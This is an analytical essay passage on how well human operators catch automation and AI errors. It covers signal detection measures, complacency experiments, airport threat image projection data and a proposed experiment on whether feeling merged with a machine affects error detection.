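Reports of merging are no better as a measure of whether operators catch errors, and some researchers treat merging as over-reliance by definition. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, lists making the AI part of one's identity as a form of "emotional overreliance". The label may suit concerns about companions, but it isn't evidence that people who merge with a machine miss more of its errors, because it applies whether or not they miss any.

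### Two operators and 50 errors

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong. An operator watches and can override any of the 1,000. Overriding an action corrects it if it was wrong but creates an error otherwise.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct actions overridden, out of 950 | 20 | 2 |
| Errors left at the end | 30 | 42 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
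| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Both operators do better than the machine alone, which would leave 50 errors. Their overall accuracy looks similar, at 97.0% and 95.8%. B agrees with the machine 98.8% of the time, so a manager who judged by agreement might think she works extremely well with it.

The hit rate is the share of errors that the operator catches. She could get a perfect one by overriding everything, which is why it needs the false-alarm rate beside it, the share of correct actions that she overrides. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that every action gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong, that errors give more of it on average, and that she overrides when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or *d′* (d-prime), is the distance between the average for errors and the average for correct actions,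 measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. If both follow bell curves of the same width, then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For A this is 0.84 − (−2.03), or 2.87, and for B it is −0.84 − (−2.86), or 2.02. An operator who can't tell errors from correct actions at all scores zero. B's score depends on just two wrong overrides, and with four it would have been 1.8.

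So far A looks better on everything except false alarms. Whether her employer should prefer her depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed error. The next table gives the total harm from each arrangement, counting a missed error as 1.

| Cost of a wrong override | Operator A | Operator B | Nobody overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 40.2 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 46 | 50 |
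| 6 | 130 | 52 | 50 |

B becomes the better operator once a wrong override does more than one and two-thirds times as much harm as a missed error. This could happen if overriding meant shutting down a power station. If a wrong override did more than five times as much harm, it would be best to leave the machine alone.

B is still worse at spotting errors. If A overrode only two correct actions, as B did, she would still catch about 25 errors to B's 10. A may just need to learn that false alarms do serious harm, while B needs training or a clearer view of what the machine is doing.

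We can also work out how cautious they ought to be. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In this example it comes to

(correct actions ÷ errors) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the operator should override only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action, because the machine takes 950 correct actions for every 50 errors (950 ÷ 50 = 19). Operator A's threshold is about 5.5 and operator B's is about 42, so A overrides too readily and B not readily enough. If A raised her threshold to 19, her missed errors and needless overrides would total about 24 instead of 30.

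Catching an error helps little if the operator overrides the machine too late. The bomb-disposal operator whose gripper slipped on a car door had less than a second to react. A fair test would record how long each intervention took and count it as a miss if it came after the harm was done.

### Complacency without any merging

Engineers have worried about complacent pilots for decades. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines an operator as complacent if she checks an automated system less often than she should and performance suffers as a result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to provide the first experimental evidence that this happens.

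*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a method for testing whether an operator still catches the machine's errors. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator in 10-minute blocks. They steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press a key.

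For one group, the computer caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, 14 for half of these people and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups therefore had to look for an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block that the computer missed. People whose computer varied were soon catching more than 80% of them. People whose computer was steady continued to catch few, and whether it caught 14 or 9 made no significant difference.

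In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching malfunctions, so the steady group had to find every one themselves. They improved but still did worse than the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues think that people make up their minds about a machine too early when it always behaves the same way. That may be part of why participants missed failures, but the experimenters had also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would be watching the gauges, and to supervise the computer. Some of those who missed failures were therefore following the first instruction. In the 1993 paper, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, likewise gives attention a central role in complacency, and reports that both experts and novices are prone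 to it.

The automation's reliability may matter more than this experiment suggests. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working without automation.

People have missed a wandering pointer on a gauge without feeling merged with the machine. If a pilot who says she has merged with her aircraft overlooks a failure, we can't attribute that to the merging unless we show that she overlooks more failures than an equally busy pilot who reports no merging.

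### What changes with an AI assistant

A similar problem arises when people use AI assistants in office work. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI usually report accuracy and agreement, so they miss cases where a system's design changes how much evidence people want before they decide. Operators A and B show how easily such a change could be missed. The paper compares systems that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help people weigh the evidence for different answers. People using the hypothesis-driven systems wanted about as much evidence before deciding as they did without AI.

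People also seem to rely more on machines when a task is difficult, which is when they are less able to spot a machine's errors. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with an automated aid. They were more likely to seek its help when the task was difficult, and it influenced them more. This makes sense if the aid is good, but an unreliable aid could make performance worse.

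People who notice a machine's errors may still rely on it. Some of the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* knew that the AI was confidently wrong and compared it to gaslighting, yet they came to rely on it more. One student, who had used it for unfamiliar parts of a project, said it "started changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. These accounts are students' recollections and don't include a count of errors, but they suggest that a test should give people credit for errors they corrected or stopped, not for errors that merely annoyed them.

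### Planting errors on purpose

In ordinary work, nobody has a complete list of the machine's mistakes. Airports handle a similar problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security screener notices them.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a planted image to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspicious item, she learned immediately whether it was planted. If it was, she inspected the bag again without it.

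The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare screeners' scores on planted images with their performance on something closer to the real task. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and those who did better on planted images also found more of these. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images would find about 85% of the real items, compared with 79% for an average screener. But the planted images were easier to find than the real items, so a screener who spots 90% of planted images won't necessarily spot 90% of real bombs.

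Judging one screener reliably takes a lot of planted images. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images, or over 12,000 bags per screener, since 2.9% of bags had a planted image. By the last six months, most screeners were finding nearly all the planted images, and telling them apart with a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than anyone had seen. A company with a dozen operators could probably use planted errors to test the group, but it should be cautious about ranking individuals.

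The airport's system also couldn't count false alarms properly. It recorded hits and misses, but many of the bags that screeners rejected contained other banned items, such as oversized bottles. As the example of A and B shows, false alarms matter, because a screener who stopped every second bag could look very good on hits and misses alone.

Planting errors may make people better at catching real ones, since people tend to miss things that turn up rarely and planted images make threats less rare. The hit rate at this airport rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the pictures, and no comparison group worked without them. The 1992 gauge experiment gives some grounds for doubt, because people in the steady group had real failures to catch in every block and still missed many. An organisation that plants errors might do well to vary how often they appear.

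Screeners still tire when planted images are used. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that used these images to track screeners through a shift. Under a high workload, the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then dropped increasingly fast. Breaks can help people recover. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, which requires enough staff to rotate.

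Outside airports, a planted error can be dangerous. A software company that plants a security hole in a code change must make sure it is removed before release. Operators of aircraft and surgical robots are best tested in a simulator, but there they presumably expect trouble and may look harder for it than they would in routine work.

### Warnings, first opinions and practice

Telling people what to look for is easy and sometimes works. *Avatar error in your favor* (Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a virtual arm gradually drifted away from the angle of the person's real arm. People could miss a difference of 45 degrees without a warning, but only about 18 degrees with one. General advice is less effective. The 2010 review found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that an aid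 fails to flag and to follow the aid when it is wrong.

Another option is for people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a strict version in which a person and an AI each judge a case independently. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose there are two possible answers, each person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The final answer is then right with probability

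*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one is right and the second person sides with that one. If people and AI are each right 80% of the time, the result is 89.6%, a large gain over 80%. The second person has to look at 32% of cases.

The machine in the earlier example is right 95% of the time. Combining it with people who are right 80% of the time gives 94.4% accuracy, slightly worse than the machine alone. The people would have to be right more than 81% of the time to improve on it. The gain also shrinks if people and AI find the same cases hard, as they often will. So this remedy suits machines that are about as good as the people supervising them, and organisations that can pay for a second opinion. A cheaper version, in which one person writes down an answer before seeing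 the machine's, would at least record how often she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

Uncertainty displays are meant to direct an operator's attention to the actions most likely to be wrong. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which are errors, and marks 100 actions as doubtful, including 40 of the errors. If an operator checks those 100, 40% of what she checks will be errors, compared with 5% of all actions. But if she learns to check only marked actions, she will miss the other ten errors. If the marks were no better than random, she would miss about 45. These figures are invented, and an organisation would have to measure the real ones for its own system, especially the number of errors left unmarked.

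It is harder to see how software could detect when someone's reliance is wrong and a prompt is needed. Software can detect that an operator accepts nearly everything, but an ideal operator of this machine would accept 95% of its actions and B accepts 98.8%, a difference of about four actions in a hundred. The software could use other clues, such as whether B opened the evidence before accepting. Each false prompt would take time, and after enough of them she would probably dismiss the warranted ones without reading them. A trial should therefore count hits and wrong overrides with and without the prompts, not how often people click on them.

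Practice without the machine keeps up the skills people need to recognise a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that they notice one. In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, people alternated between 10 minutes with one task automated and 10 minutes with everything under manual control. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. But while the task was automated, they reported only between a quarter and a half of the small deviations in how the computer did it. The 2010 review also concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The surest remedy in this research may be the one from the 1993 paper, giving the person watching the machine nothing else to do, though it is also among the most expensive.

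### Do people who merge miss more errors?

Several experiments have measured both something like merging and some kind of performance. In *Beyond Task Performance* (Kille, Robens and colleagues, 2025), people drilled rows of holes in boards with a cordless drill attached to a robot arm. The robot pulled the drill towards the correct position and angle at one of four strengths, from no guidance to very firm. Each of the 26 people whose data were analysed tried all four.

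Flow and sense of agency were highest with light guidance, but the holes were most accurate with the firmest. Agency averaged 5.2 out of 7 with light guidance, compared with 4.0 with no guidance and 3.3 with the firmest. Embodiment was highest with light or medium guidance, but reached only about 3.6. People may have felt more in control with light guidance than with none because the robot carried the full weight of the drill in every mode except the one without guidance, where it carried only half a kilogram.

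Kille and colleagues write that a strong sense of agency reduces over-reliance and complacency, citing Wen and colleagues. The students in Wen's study felt more in control while the computer was discarding up to half of their commands, which hardly supports the claim. Several of the same researchers had predicted in *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) that closely coupled people and machines would make few errors. The drill experiment can't test that prediction for the machine's errors, because the robot never pulled towards the wrong place.

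Delahaye and colleagues tested how often people notice software changing their virtual movements. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a virtual body copying their movements, and had to lift the correct finger as buttons slid towards their hands. Sometimes the software moved a different virtual finger from the one they had lifted, which either corrected a mistake or caused one. Participants had practised recognising these swaps and were supposed to press a pedal whenever they saw one. They noticed only about 24% of the swaps, and were less likely to notice one that corrected a mistake than one that spoiled a correct move. In an older experiment by Logan and colleagues, skilled typists similarly took credit for corrections the computer had made and blamed themselves for errors it had inserted.

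The swaps do test whether people notice a machine departing from their intentions, and the results are discouraging. But everyone played with a body that normally followed their own movements, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed more swaps if the body had felt less like theirs.

*EEG signature of breaks in embodiment in VR* compared virtual bodies that had been made to feel more or less like the participant's own. The experimenters then introduced a mismatch between what participants saw and where they felt their limbs to be. The mismatch changed ownership ratings only for the body that had felt like theirs. This fits the idea that people who have embodied a machine are quicker to sense when it stops following them. However, a person who never felt that the body was hers has little ownership to lose, so her rating might not change even if she noticed the mismatch.

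*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) provides the nearest evidence for AI advisers. People who felt more related to the AI over-relied on it more (correlation 0.22), but they were also more accurate (0.26). Both could happen if the AI is usually right, because people who go along with it will get more answers right and also accept more of its mistakes. The questions about relatedness included some about trust, so the result can't show what feeling connected does by itself.

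There is even less evidence on flow. Murch and colleagues found no significant link between gamblers' absorption and how many red squares they missed, and *Hyperfocus* calls its own account of how absorbed people lose track of their surroundings "mostly speculative".

There seems to be no published experiment that measured how strongly operators felt merged with their machines and also counted both the machine errors they caught and the correct machine actions they overrode, although a short search could have missed one. A simple design would have operators use a remote robot hand, partly guided by software, to put pegs into marked holes. Before each block of trials, the experimenter would try to produce the rubber hand illusion with the robot hand, using matched brushstrokes for one group and mismatched ones for the other. This should change how much the hand feels like the operator's own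 without suggesting that the controls are faulty. Both groups would do the same task with the same equipment.

On about one trial in twenty, the software would make an error, causing the hand either to lag half a second behind the operator or to move smoothly to the wrong hole. She could stop the hand with a pedal, and the experimenters would record hits, false alarms and reaction times.

These tests would need more people than most of these studies had. If merging explained 4% of the differences in how well people catch errors, a test would need about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. Comparing individuals would also take many planted errors. If operators needed as many as the airport screeners did, each would have to do about 2,000 trials to get a moderately reliable score. The comparison between the two kinds of error would be the most useful result, because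 operators who feel that the hand is theirs might stop it sooner than others do when it lags, but later when it moves smoothly to the wrong hole.
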